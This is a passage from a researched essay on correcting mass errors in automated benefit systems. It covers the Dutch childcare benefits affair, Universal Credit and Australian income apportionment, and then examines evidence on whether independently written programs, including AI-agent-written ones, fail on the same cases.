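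The AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Their suppliers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and monitor performance after release. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

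Most encoded rules are probably outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A program that adds up July's wages and deducts half fits that description, and so would MiDAS's averaging formula. BOSCO, which checks applicants against conditions in a decree, very likely does too.

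The boundary is less clear for more complex software. The same recital counts some systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI, so an expert system that draws its own conclusions from a large body of rules might qualify. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies when an AI model drafts the rules from the statute, because people alone did not define them, even if the finished program only follows fixed instructions. An agency might use machine learning to choose whose earnings to check and a hand-written formula to calculate the debt. The Act could then require the agency to monitor how the system selects people, but not whether the formula follows the law.

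## How can a mistake made in thousands of cases be put right?

Once an agency or a court accepts that a rule is wrong, someone has to end its use, find everyone it affected, work out what each person should have received, repay the difference, and compensate people for the harm they suffered in the meantime.

| Step | What the agency needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the rule | Authority to change the code, guidance or regulation | Officials keep using it while lawyers argue |
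| Find the people | Records that staff can search, and current addresses | Staff have deleted old files, or people have moved or died |
| Recompute | The original data, plus any facts the correct rule uses | Nobody collected those facts at the time |
| Repay | Legal power to reopen old decisions | A time limit applies, or the new rule covers only the future |
| Compensate | Evidence of what the error caused | Debt, illness and eviction usually have several causes |

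Recomputing old claims can take very little work. If the agency that runs the invented benefit has kept every wage and its date, a programmer can correct the rule, run it over those claims and list everyone due £300. Listing 100,000 people takes little more work than listing ten.

But the correct rule may need facts that the wrong one ignored. If employers reported only the date of payment, the program can't tell an August wage paid early from a second wage for July. Staff then have to ask each employer or claimant, so the work again grows with the number of claims. In Denmark, a software error cut people's benefits under a rule about hours worked in the past year. Councils checked every case by hand, which took 30 minutes to three hours per case, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration*. At that rate, 10,000 cases would take 5,000 to 30,000 hours.

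Compensation is harder still, because the same line of code harmed each family differently. Suppose one of the underpaid claimants missed her rent and lost her home. The program can calculate the missing £300, but somebody has to find out whether the landlord would have evicted her anyway, what the move cost, and whether it made her ill or separated her from her children.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

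The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and parents must pay the rest. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks the details later. For years, officials took the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share was entitled to nothing.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000 of it. A mother can prove that she paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share. Under a proportionate reading, the benefit would cover five-sixths of the €11,500 she can account for, so she would repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she would have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so appealing did not help parents on this point.

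When officials looked for fraud, they made things worse by stopping payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency and refusing payment plans to people they accused of intent or gross negligence. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists what the government now treats as signs of bias against a parent. The signs are that staff stopped the benefit without looking at the parent's case, asked for far too many documents, ran a zero-tolerance investigation, failed to ask again when something was missing, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

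Software had a narrower role. From 2013, a risk model that learned from past cases chose applications for staff to check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. How much a small mistake cost the applicant depended on the reading of the law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 complaints from parents and found indirect racial discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

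In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and the following month it resigned over the affair. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied. The recovery agency had recognised 43,753 as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400.

The award returns the lost benefit and adds 25% for material damage, plus €500 for every half-year from the first bad news to the agency's decision. A parent who lost €8,000 and waited ten years would be due €8,000, €2,000 and €10,000, or €20,000 in total. The minimum award is €30,000, so the parent would get that instead. The government told the Dutch senate that about 60% of recognised victims received exactly the minimum (Eerste Kamer, 2026). For parents above the minimum, each year the agency takes to decide adds €1,000.

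Putting the mistake right costs far more than the benefit money returned to families. The awards come to about €1.8 billion. Even if all of that were returned benefit, it would be less than a sixth of the €11.3 billion the government had budgeted for 2020 to 2028. The budget also has to cover up to €10,000 for each of about 120,000 children, payments to former partners and bereaved relatives, help with debts, further damages, and a recovery agency with the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff.

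Finding the victims took much of that effort. The agency began with a quick check of each application, then went through the records year by year and asked parents for their own account. This fuller review identified about 14,740 victims whom the quick check had missed, a third of the final total. About 360 parents were still waiting for it at the end of 2025, some because the agency could not reach them.

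The agency may also have paid people it shouldn't have. In 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The dispute concerns parents whose benefit stopped because they had supposedly not answered a letter. If the tax authority never sent the letter, the parent was wronged. The recovery agency had not used the old mailing records to check this. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, rejects NRC's account. She has argued in writing that the records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. She has refused to reassess everyone because it would frighten families the government had promised certainty.

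Many claims remain open. By the end of 2025 the agency had received 19,903 objections to its decisions and had closed 11,200. Parents fully or partly won 37% of the objections it ruled on.

More than 20,000 parents had also claimed for further damage by June 2026, and the ministry expected 26,000. A committee had been assessing these losses individually, which would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government is therefore moving parents to routes that pay standard amounts for common kinds of harm. One of these, MijnHerstel, had dealt with just over 500 parents in its first six months, and about 75 had signed a settlement. Parents with larger losses can still ask for an individual calculation, but they have to show that the benefits affair plausibly caused each loss.

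The government still aims to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments for late decisions were no longer an effective incentive for the government to decide faster.

### Universal Credit and the cost of changing the computer

In Danielle Johnson's case, the British government was reluctant even to stop applying the rule. It accepted that counting two wages in one period had arbitrary results and served no purpose of Universal Credit. But it argued that the system needed clear rules, and that a fix would cost at least £7.35 million. In evidence that Meers quotes, an official said the earnings calculator would have to be "essentially rebuilt from scratch". Another official estimated that letting staff alter assessment periods would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds. Correcting one claim by hand would take about an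 hour and a half.

£7.35 million spread over 85,000 claimants is about £86 each, while a working parent with four shifted paydays could lose about £736 in a year. The government's higher estimate would change that comparison, but it covered a much broader redesign than Johnson needed.

The Court of Appeal considered the aim of automation when it interpreted the regulation, but it gave the cost much less weight when it asked whether leaving the problem alone was rational. It could not accept that the program could not be modified to recognise such predictable paydays. The minister had approved the design after hearing that the computer might be able to flag large, unexpected changes in income, but it never did so.

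New regulations took effect on 16 November 2020, letting the department move one of the two wages into another period. The charity CPAG notes that the court had left the choice of remedy to the government.

The government chose a remedy that applied only to the future. The Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) concerns a hospital records assistant who had received no Universal Credit in four periods during 2020 because two wage payments fell into each. The department argued that Johnson's victory had no legal effect on decisions about periods before the new regulations. The tribunal disagreed and cancelled all four decisions, 32 months after Johnson won. It could not say how much the woman should have received, because only the secretary of state could devise a lawful calculation for the earlier periods, so she won a fresh decision rather than a sum of money.

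A recalculated award would not have made up for all the harm the rule caused. Claire Woods had studied to become an occupational therapist and needed experience in the National Health Service (NHS). The NHS paid staff on the last working day of the month, which would have disrupted her benefit, so she took a secretarial job and waited tables instead.

### Australia makes the old calculation lawful

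Australia took a different course with a method called income apportionment. Since at least 1991, officials had used it when a payslip did not show which days someone had worked. Like Robodebt, it spread earnings evenly, but over a pay period of a week or so instead of a year. The law at the time counted income in the benefit fortnight when a person "first earned, derived or received" it.

Suppose a woman earns A$700 by working from Monday to Wednesday and then loses her job. Her first benefit fortnight starts on Thursday, and her employer pays her a week later. Apportionment spreads the A$700 evenly over the seven days from Monday to Sunday, so A$400 counts as income in her benefit fortnight. The table uses the 2014–15 Newstart rates from the Robodebt example.

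| Way of counting | Income in her first benefit fortnight | Reduction in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| By the days she worked | A$0 | A$0 |
| Apportionment | A$400 | A$165 |
| By payday | A$700 | A$345 |

Apportionment takes A$165 that she was entitled to keep. But if her payslip doesn't show which days she worked, an official who goes by her payday instead of apportioning will take more than twice as much. Correcting this error could therefore leave some people worse off.

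The practice ended in December 2020, when a change in the law made payday the basis for counting wages. About 5.5 million debts, owed by about 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion, may have relied on the old practice, according to *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2025). The public did not learn that the practice was unlawful until August 2023, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a statement. The government then paused debt collection and contacted 159 people whose criminal prosecutions the error had affected. In November 2023, two people convicted in affected cases were serving custodial sentences.

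The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) describes staff's attempt to correct a sample of 1,000 debts. They found apportionment in 614 and had enough evidence to recalculate 410. Of those, 264 fell, by a median of A$99, and 119 rose, by a median of A$67. In another 15 cases, the government owed the person money. Only about 5% of the recalculations used the exact days of work, and most relied on paydays.

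The Australian government thought recalculating millions of debts would cost billions of dollars, so it asked parliament to validate them instead. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* received assent on 4 December 2025. It provides that a past decision is "taken never to have been" invalid merely because an official apportioned income. Officials recalculating old entitlements must now use the days worked if they know them, apportionment if they don't, and payday only if neither method is possible. The Act does not validate Robodebt's averaging, and it preserves some existing claims under the general law.

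In return, the government offers a payment for each affected debt from 20 September 2003 onwards. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* sets out the amounts.

| Total debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than A$200 | The full debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

Because the scheme pays per debt, someone with five debts of A$300 gets A$1,000, while someone with a single debt of A$15,000 gets A$600. Accepting a payment ends the person's right to sue over the apportionment but does not cancel the debt. Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, with a further year for people in special circumstances, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*.

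A payment of A$200 is reasonable for a typical debt, since it is about twice the median overcharge in the sample. It is much less adequate for people whose debts ran for longer. In a separate sample of tribunal cases, the debts that were reduced fell by an average of A$608. People also have to apply, often about very old debts. The government expected about 900,000 applicants, fewer than a third of those potentially affected.

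The government called apportionment a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, which puts the average age of the debts at 19 years. The government also argued in its impact analysis that the method must have been reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". This is weak evidence, because claimants have nothing to compare a calculation with when every official makes the same one, and few would pay a lawyer to contest a median debt of A$330.

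Matthew Chaplin contested his debt. He had worked irregular hours in a grocery shop while receiving a student benefit, and in 2019 the department demanded A$911.98. He argued that if nobody could establish when he had earned his wages, the department could not count them at all. In June 2026, the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected this argument in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), holding that under the old law such wages counted when he received them. After nearly seven years of litigation, he was left with the debt of A$806.16 that a tribunal had calculated, about A$106 less than the original demand.

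The department's secretary, Lye (2026), responded by directing people to the payment scheme. Chaplin's lawyers want the government to contact affected people directly. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) also calls for a six-year limit on pursuing old debts.

### Four ways to get a remedy

| Route | Whom it reaches | Main advantage | Main weakness |
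|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | The person who appeals | A judge examines one person's facts closely | The agency can keep using the rule on everyone else |
| Class action | Everyone who fits the definition of the class | It can make an unwilling government pay many people at once | The definition leaves people out, and legal costs can reduce the payments |
| The agency's own review | Everyone staff can identify | People need not know that they were wronged | The agency sets the pace and judges its own mistake |
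| Legislation | Everyone the law names | It can override time limits and set standard payments | It can also take away people's claims |

An individual case can help others if it reaches a higher court. Johnson's case led to new regulations, although they took effect more than three years after she made her claim. The tribunal decisions against Robodebt helped only the people who had appealed.

Class actions can leave out people with a closely related problem. The Robodebt settlements excluded about 202,000 people whose debts were based on payslips and similar records. The Parliamentary Library thinks many of these debts probably relied on income apportionment. If so, they were also calculated unlawfully, but by a different method. It is unclear whether the 2025 Act validates these debts, because it does not specify whether its exception for Robodebt covers only debts based on averaged tax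 data.

An agency's own review is the best route when its records already identify the victims. The Dutch recovery agency runs a smaller scheme this way for people wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence over housing, healthcare and child benefits. Nobody has to apply, and the scheme had paid about 4,800 people by the end of 2025, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. But a review depends on the agency's willingness to look for its own mistakes, and Michigan began its review only under federal pressure.

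Legislation can help or harm the people affected. Dutch law let most victims receive €30,000 without proving they had lost that much. The Australian Act also gave people a modest payment without proof of loss, but it first removed the main legal flaw in their debts. That may well have been a practical answer when the median overcharge was A$99, but a government that had taken much more could use the same power.

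### Is a shared error easier to correct?

Coglianese and Lai argue that one program is easier to correct than many officials, and they are largely right about future decisions. Programmers can change a rule for everyone on the same day, while a department that sends out new guidance can't be sure that all its staff will interpret it the same way.

The evidence on correcting past decisions is mixed. Once the Australian government began refunding Robodebt payments, it returned nearly all the money within about four months, because it did not try to work out what each person actually owed. Staff spent more than four years on the scattered errors in the State Pension and reviewed nearly seven cases for each underpayment they found, because finding one forgotten prompt did not help them find others.

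Income apportionment was also a shared error, but the government found it too expensive to undo. The British carers' debts came largely from shared guidance as well, yet staff expect to review about eight cases for each carer they help. Both times, officials had not kept the facts needed for a correct decision. Errors should be easier to correct when software stores its inputs, although the Danish councils still checked files by hand.

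A shared cause also does little to make compensation easier. Suppose an error costs 10,000 people £300 each, and 500 of them lose their homes or fall ill as a result. A program might recalculate all the payments in an afternoon, but if each serious case takes a caseworker 40 hours, the 500 cases will take 20,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. Scattered errors with the same consequences would take just as many hours, but they would probably arrive over many years, and an ordinary complaints team might keep up. After a shared error, the agency has to hire and train people while the victims wait, and their debts may grow.

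## Do independently written programs fail on different cases?

Correcting a shared error can take years, so it is better for agencies to catch it before it affects anyone's payment. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have a method that might help, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each case and uses the majority answer.

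The idea of letting several programs vote comes from hardware. If an aircraft carries three identical sensors, they will probably wear out at different times, so two good ones can outvote a broken one. Programs don't wear out, and three copies of one program contain the same mistakes from the start. N-version programming therefore uses versions that deliberately differ in their authors, methods, languages or models (design diversity), in the hope that they will fail on different cases.

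Suppose three versions of a benefit program each get a claim wrong with a small probability p, and their failures are independent. The majority is wrong if at least two versions are. Any given pair fails together with probability p², and there are three pairs, so the majority fails with probability about 3p². (The exact figure is 3p² − 2p³, because adding up the pairs counts a failure of all three versions three times.) If each version fails once in 1,000 claims, the majority fails about three times in a million, or more than 300 times less often than a single version does.

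A small correlation removes most of this benefit. By the formula given earlier for two reviewers, a correlation of 0.01 raises the chance that a given pair of versions fails together from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 101 in a million. The method's value therefore depends on how often two or more versions give a wrong answer to the same input, which engineers call a coincident failure.

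### Twenty-seven students and one missile interceptor

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first large experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, was whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. Each program produced 241 results per test case, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

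An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before they began. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions by email. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. A program that fails once in 1,000 cases would still have about an 82% chance of passing. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

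Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed, and even the worst was right in 99%. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates from each program's failure rate that there would have been about 127 such cases if the failures had been independent. Three or more programs failed together in 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected from the same failure rates under independence.

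The shared faults turned up at both universities, so where the students studied did not explain the pattern. Some of the faults were incomplete geometric checks. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed in every case where the second did.

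However, programs with the same mistake sometimes failed on different cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same case only eight times.

Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that at least two programs in an average group of three would fail in about 37 cases per million, while an average single program would fail in 702. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for the group would have been about one.

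### What the critics said

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent it, and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis dismissed the participants as "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students. They added that one of their participants, with more than ten years of professional experience, had written a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

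The critics also thought that 200 test cases were far too few. The experimenters replied that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 cases only checked whether a program was fit to enter the experiment. The programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. More testing might not have removed the shared mistakes, since people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

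Another complaint was that the task was too small to allow much variety. Its specification was six pages long, while one at UCLA ran to 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, so it left programmers less freedom. This is a good answer, and it applies to benefits software too, because an agency that specifies every step of a calculation has already made most of the choices its programmers might have made differently.

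The critics mainly claimed that a more disciplined process would produce different results, and they pointed to a UCLA experiment that had found very few identical faults. But nobody had tested whether failures in that experiment were independent, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found several examples of this in the students' programs.

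Later experiments partly support each side. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) studied twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers at four universities had written for NASA. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that an average group of three versions still failed a quarter as often as a single version, partly because many teams had misunderstood the specification.

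In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the same aerospace program from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) tested the programs on 100,000 random cases in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Thirty programs never failed, and the other four had 57 coincident failures. Given how often each program failed, about 63 would be expected if the failures were independent, so on this measure the programs did as well as the critics had hoped. But four failing programs are too few to establish a general rule, and one badly written program was involved in all 57 coincident failures.

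Cai and colleagues estimate that voting among three programs made failures 900 to 20,000 times rarer. That seems too high, because they count each coincident failure in only one possible group of three, although each pair of programs belongs to 32 such groups. Counting the failures in every group they affect makes failures roughly 450 times rarer, which is still excellent. A clear specification and careful development can evidently reduce coincident failures, as the critics had argued.

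### The same task for AI coding agents

N-version programming was long used only in systems such as aircraft and railway signals, because three versions need three teams, which is expensive. AI coding agents, which write and test software from written instructions, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with agents instead of students.

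Twenty-three AI models in five agent systems were each asked to write the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 attempts. Twelve of these produced no usable program, five crashed, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-case test. The remaining 48 were then tested on a million random cases.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million cases | 27 | 48 |
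| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single program | 702 | 387 |
| Cases in which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The figures for groups of three students' programs, and for groups with independent failures, follow from the published counts.

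On average, the agents wrote more reliable programs than the students, but groups of three agent-written programs failed more often than groups of three student-written ones. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random cases, but it suggests that the agents' mistakes were more alike. The number of coincident failures doesn't show this, because a case counts once whether two programs fail on it or eighteen do.

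Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. To check this, a program must find the smallest circle that covers all three. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, a circle with a radius of 5 covers the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all of them has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

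The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several AI companies. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs from different agent systems, leaving out those that never failed. Of the 158 pairs, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different languages did not help much either, since 81 of 146 such pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs from OpenAI's Codex system that passed the 200-case test never failed.

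Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity explains a smaller group of failures, where the specification didn't say which of two equivalent angles to compare and rounding made the results differ. But the circle mistake looks more like a familiar formula used in the wrong place, since whether three points fit inside a circle is not an ambiguous question.

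Ron and colleagues then simulated majority voting for all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make voting look somewhat better than it was for most programs. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that one program. Voting worked well against it because few other programs shared its mistakes.

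Voting helped much less with the circle mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If they all shared the mistake, the wrong programs would outvote the right one in any group with at least two of them, which is about 31% of groups. Almost exactly that share of groups failed. The worst groups failed 419 times, so voting did not remove the shared mistake in those groups.

### Voting on 224 problems

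The interceptor is only one task, and its geometry might be unusually likely to produce shared mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve AI models attempted each problem in five languages, with three styles of instruction and five tries at each combination, producing about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded those that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on an average of about 30 more tests.

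They measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered. Suppose one program solves a problem completely 80% of the time, and a vote among three programs would do so 90% of the time if their failures were independent. If voting reaches 84%, it has gained 4 of a possible 10 percentage points, a score of 0.4. A score of 1 would mean that voting helped as much as it would with independent failures, and 0 that it didn't help.

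| How the researchers formed the groups | Score with three programs | Score with five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same AI model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Average reliability, meaning the share of programs or groups that passed every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Using different models helped most, and asking one model for more versions helped least. Changing the instructions, even to request unconventional solutions, made little difference.

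Some pairs of models complemented each other better than others. Groups built from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. This score measures how much voting adds to what the programs could already do, so a high-scoring group is not necessarily the most reliable. No combination was more reliable than the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

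An agency that knew which program was best could therefore use that one. Nogueira and colleagues could identify it because they had correct solutions to every problem. An agency that has only its own specification to test against may not be able to identify the best program, but voting would at least protect it from choosing a very bad one.

The estimate of possible gains assumes that, for a given program, every test is equally likely to cause a failure. Real tests differ in difficulty, and if programs fail on the same hard tests, their failures will look correlated even if the programmers have nothing else in common. The researchers partly allowed for this by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 72% on extreme inputs.

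They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem required programs to work out whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs for this problem had 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall features, such as the size of the grid, instead of tracing how the values were arranged. An agency that counted only patterns of failure would overestimate how different its programs were.

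The twelve models did not include the largest available at the time, and stronger models had less in common with the others, so newer models may do better. But Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independence, because each is short and clear and has a single correct behaviour.

### One specification for everyone

In all these experiments, programmers worked from an existing specification, and the researchers could tell which results were right. Under those conditions, separately written programs usually failed on the same cases more often than they would have by chance. Voting helped on average, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Hong Kong was the main exception. For an agency, this is moderately good news about programming slips. If one of three teams types 0.05 instead of 0.5 when deducting half of a claimant's wages,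 the other two will probably outvote it.

Taking a vote among independently written programs helps much less when the instruction itself misreads the law. If three teams correctly follow the instruction to add all wages dated in July, their programs will all pay the claimant the same wrong amount, £100, and the vote will be unanimous. A reference program written from the same instruction would agree with them, so an experiment of this kind would record no failure. As in any validation, someone has to work from the statute to find the mistake.

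Engineers met this problem long before agencies began using AI. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. The programmers were experienced and worked carefully. When researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from something missing or ambiguous in the requirements. In a German reactor experiment, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Bishop warned that relying too much on separate programs could produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

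Separate teams can still reveal an unclear rule by asking about it. Bishop reports that the NASA teams asked an average of 150 questions each, partly because their first specification was poor. In such experiments, organisers send important clarifications to every team so that all the programs solve the same problem. An agency that did this would remove differences between the programs that might have exposed a contested reading. If one team asked whether a wage paid on 31 July could belong to August, whoever answered would settle a legal question for all three teams.

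An agency could also investigate disagreements instead of settling them by vote. Suppose two teams' programs add both wages together and the third assigns the early one to August. If the agency follows the majority, it pays £100 and ignores the only sign that something might be wrong. Some safety systems stop when their programs disagree. When Knight and Leveson wrote, Swedish railways were running two separately written programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

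Comparing the outputs of independently written programs can work well for finding faults before a system goes into use. Researchers found 31 of 33 faults when they retested early versions of the three reactor programs and analysed every disagreement. They found 18 of 27 in a test of the students' interceptor programs, which counted a fault as found only if the majority was right. The programs and faults were different, but Bishop thinks the voting rule explains part of the gap, because it misses cases where two wrong programs outvote a correct one.

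## Why do independent authors make the same mistakes?

Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the interceptor problem they had found hardest. The answers were very similar, although the students had worked separately. Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), had already proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written entirely separately will still tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others.

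### How difficulty links separate programs

Many teams could have written the agency's program, and some proportion of them would have got a given benefit claim, x, wrong. That proportion, d(x), is the difficulty of the claim, and it is also the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on x. The average difficulty of all the claims the agency receives, E[d], is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen claim.

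Now suppose two teams work without any contact. On claim x, each program fails with probability d(x), and one team's mistake has no effect on the other's, so both fail with probability d(x)². The average of this over all claims is E[d²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

Chance that both programs fail = E[d]² + Var(d)

The first term is what independent failures would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every claim is equally hard, so separate work produces independent failures only in that case. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

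Suppose 10% of claims are hard, perhaps because a wage arrives near the end of a month, and each team has a 20% chance of getting a hard claim wrong. Every team gets the other claims right. Each program then fails on 2% of all claims. Two programs both fail on 4% of the hard claims, which is 0.4% of all claims. That is ten times the 0.04% expected if their failures were independent across all claims.

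The two programs' failures are correlated only because both programs process the same claim. Overall, the second program has a 2% chance of failing. If the first has failed, the claim must be a hard one, so the second's chance of failing is 20%. The correlation between their failures is the variance of d, 0.0036, divided by 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.18.

This also makes voting less effective. At least two of the three programs fail on 10.4% of hard claims, so the majority is wrong on 1.04% of all claims. If the programs failed independently, the majority would be wrong on 0.12% of all claims, and voting would divide the number of errors by 17 instead of about 2.

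In every row of the next table, a single program fails on 2% of claims. Only the way the difficulty is spread changes.

| Share of claims that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard claim | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.04% | 0.58% |
| 4% | 50% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 1.6% | 2.24% | 2.36% |
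| 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Voting helps when fewer than half the teams get a claim wrong, but makes matters worse when most do, because they outvote the teams that got it right. In the last row, every team makes the same mistake, as they would if they all followed an instruction based on a misreading of the law, so adding teams changes nothing.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is better on average than a single program if no input makes more than half the programmers' versions fail. They also construct an example in which seven versions work best and adding more makes failures more common. In another example, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than 10% of the programmers' versions fail. An engineer who assumed that versions fail independently would order five to bring failures below one in a billion, but would actually need seventeen.

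These results are averages over all the teams an agency might have hired, so two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different claims. An agency also can't work out d(x) for a new program, since it would need many separately written versions to do so. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude from this that if two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, nobody can claim they will fail together once in a million without measuring how often they do.

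### What makes a case hard for everyone

A case is difficult in this sense whenever many programmers get it wrong, even if it takes little thought. Cai and colleagues compared the mistakes in their Hong Kong programs with those in NASA's, which American students had written 17 years earlier in a different programming language. In both projects, shared faults were most common in the part that displayed results, although that part was simple and clearly specified. Cai and colleagues think programmers tended to overlook it because it seemed easy and unimportant. Eleven of the 20 NASA teams and four of the 34 Hong Kong teams also forgot to cut each sensor reading down to 12 binary digits. Testers found these faults before accepting the programs.

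Shared training can spread a mistake or prevent it. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' comparison of cosines on a poor understanding of numerical analysis, a gap that a whole class can share. Some of the NASA programs tried to divide by zero when every sensor had failed, but none of the Hong Kong programs did. Cai and colleagues suggest that programming courses had by then taught students to avoid this error.

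Authors who never meet may also consult the same books. Knight and Leveson let their students use any reference they liked because two competing companies might well use the same geometry text. Two teams writing a benefit program could likewise look up "earnings" in the same official manual.

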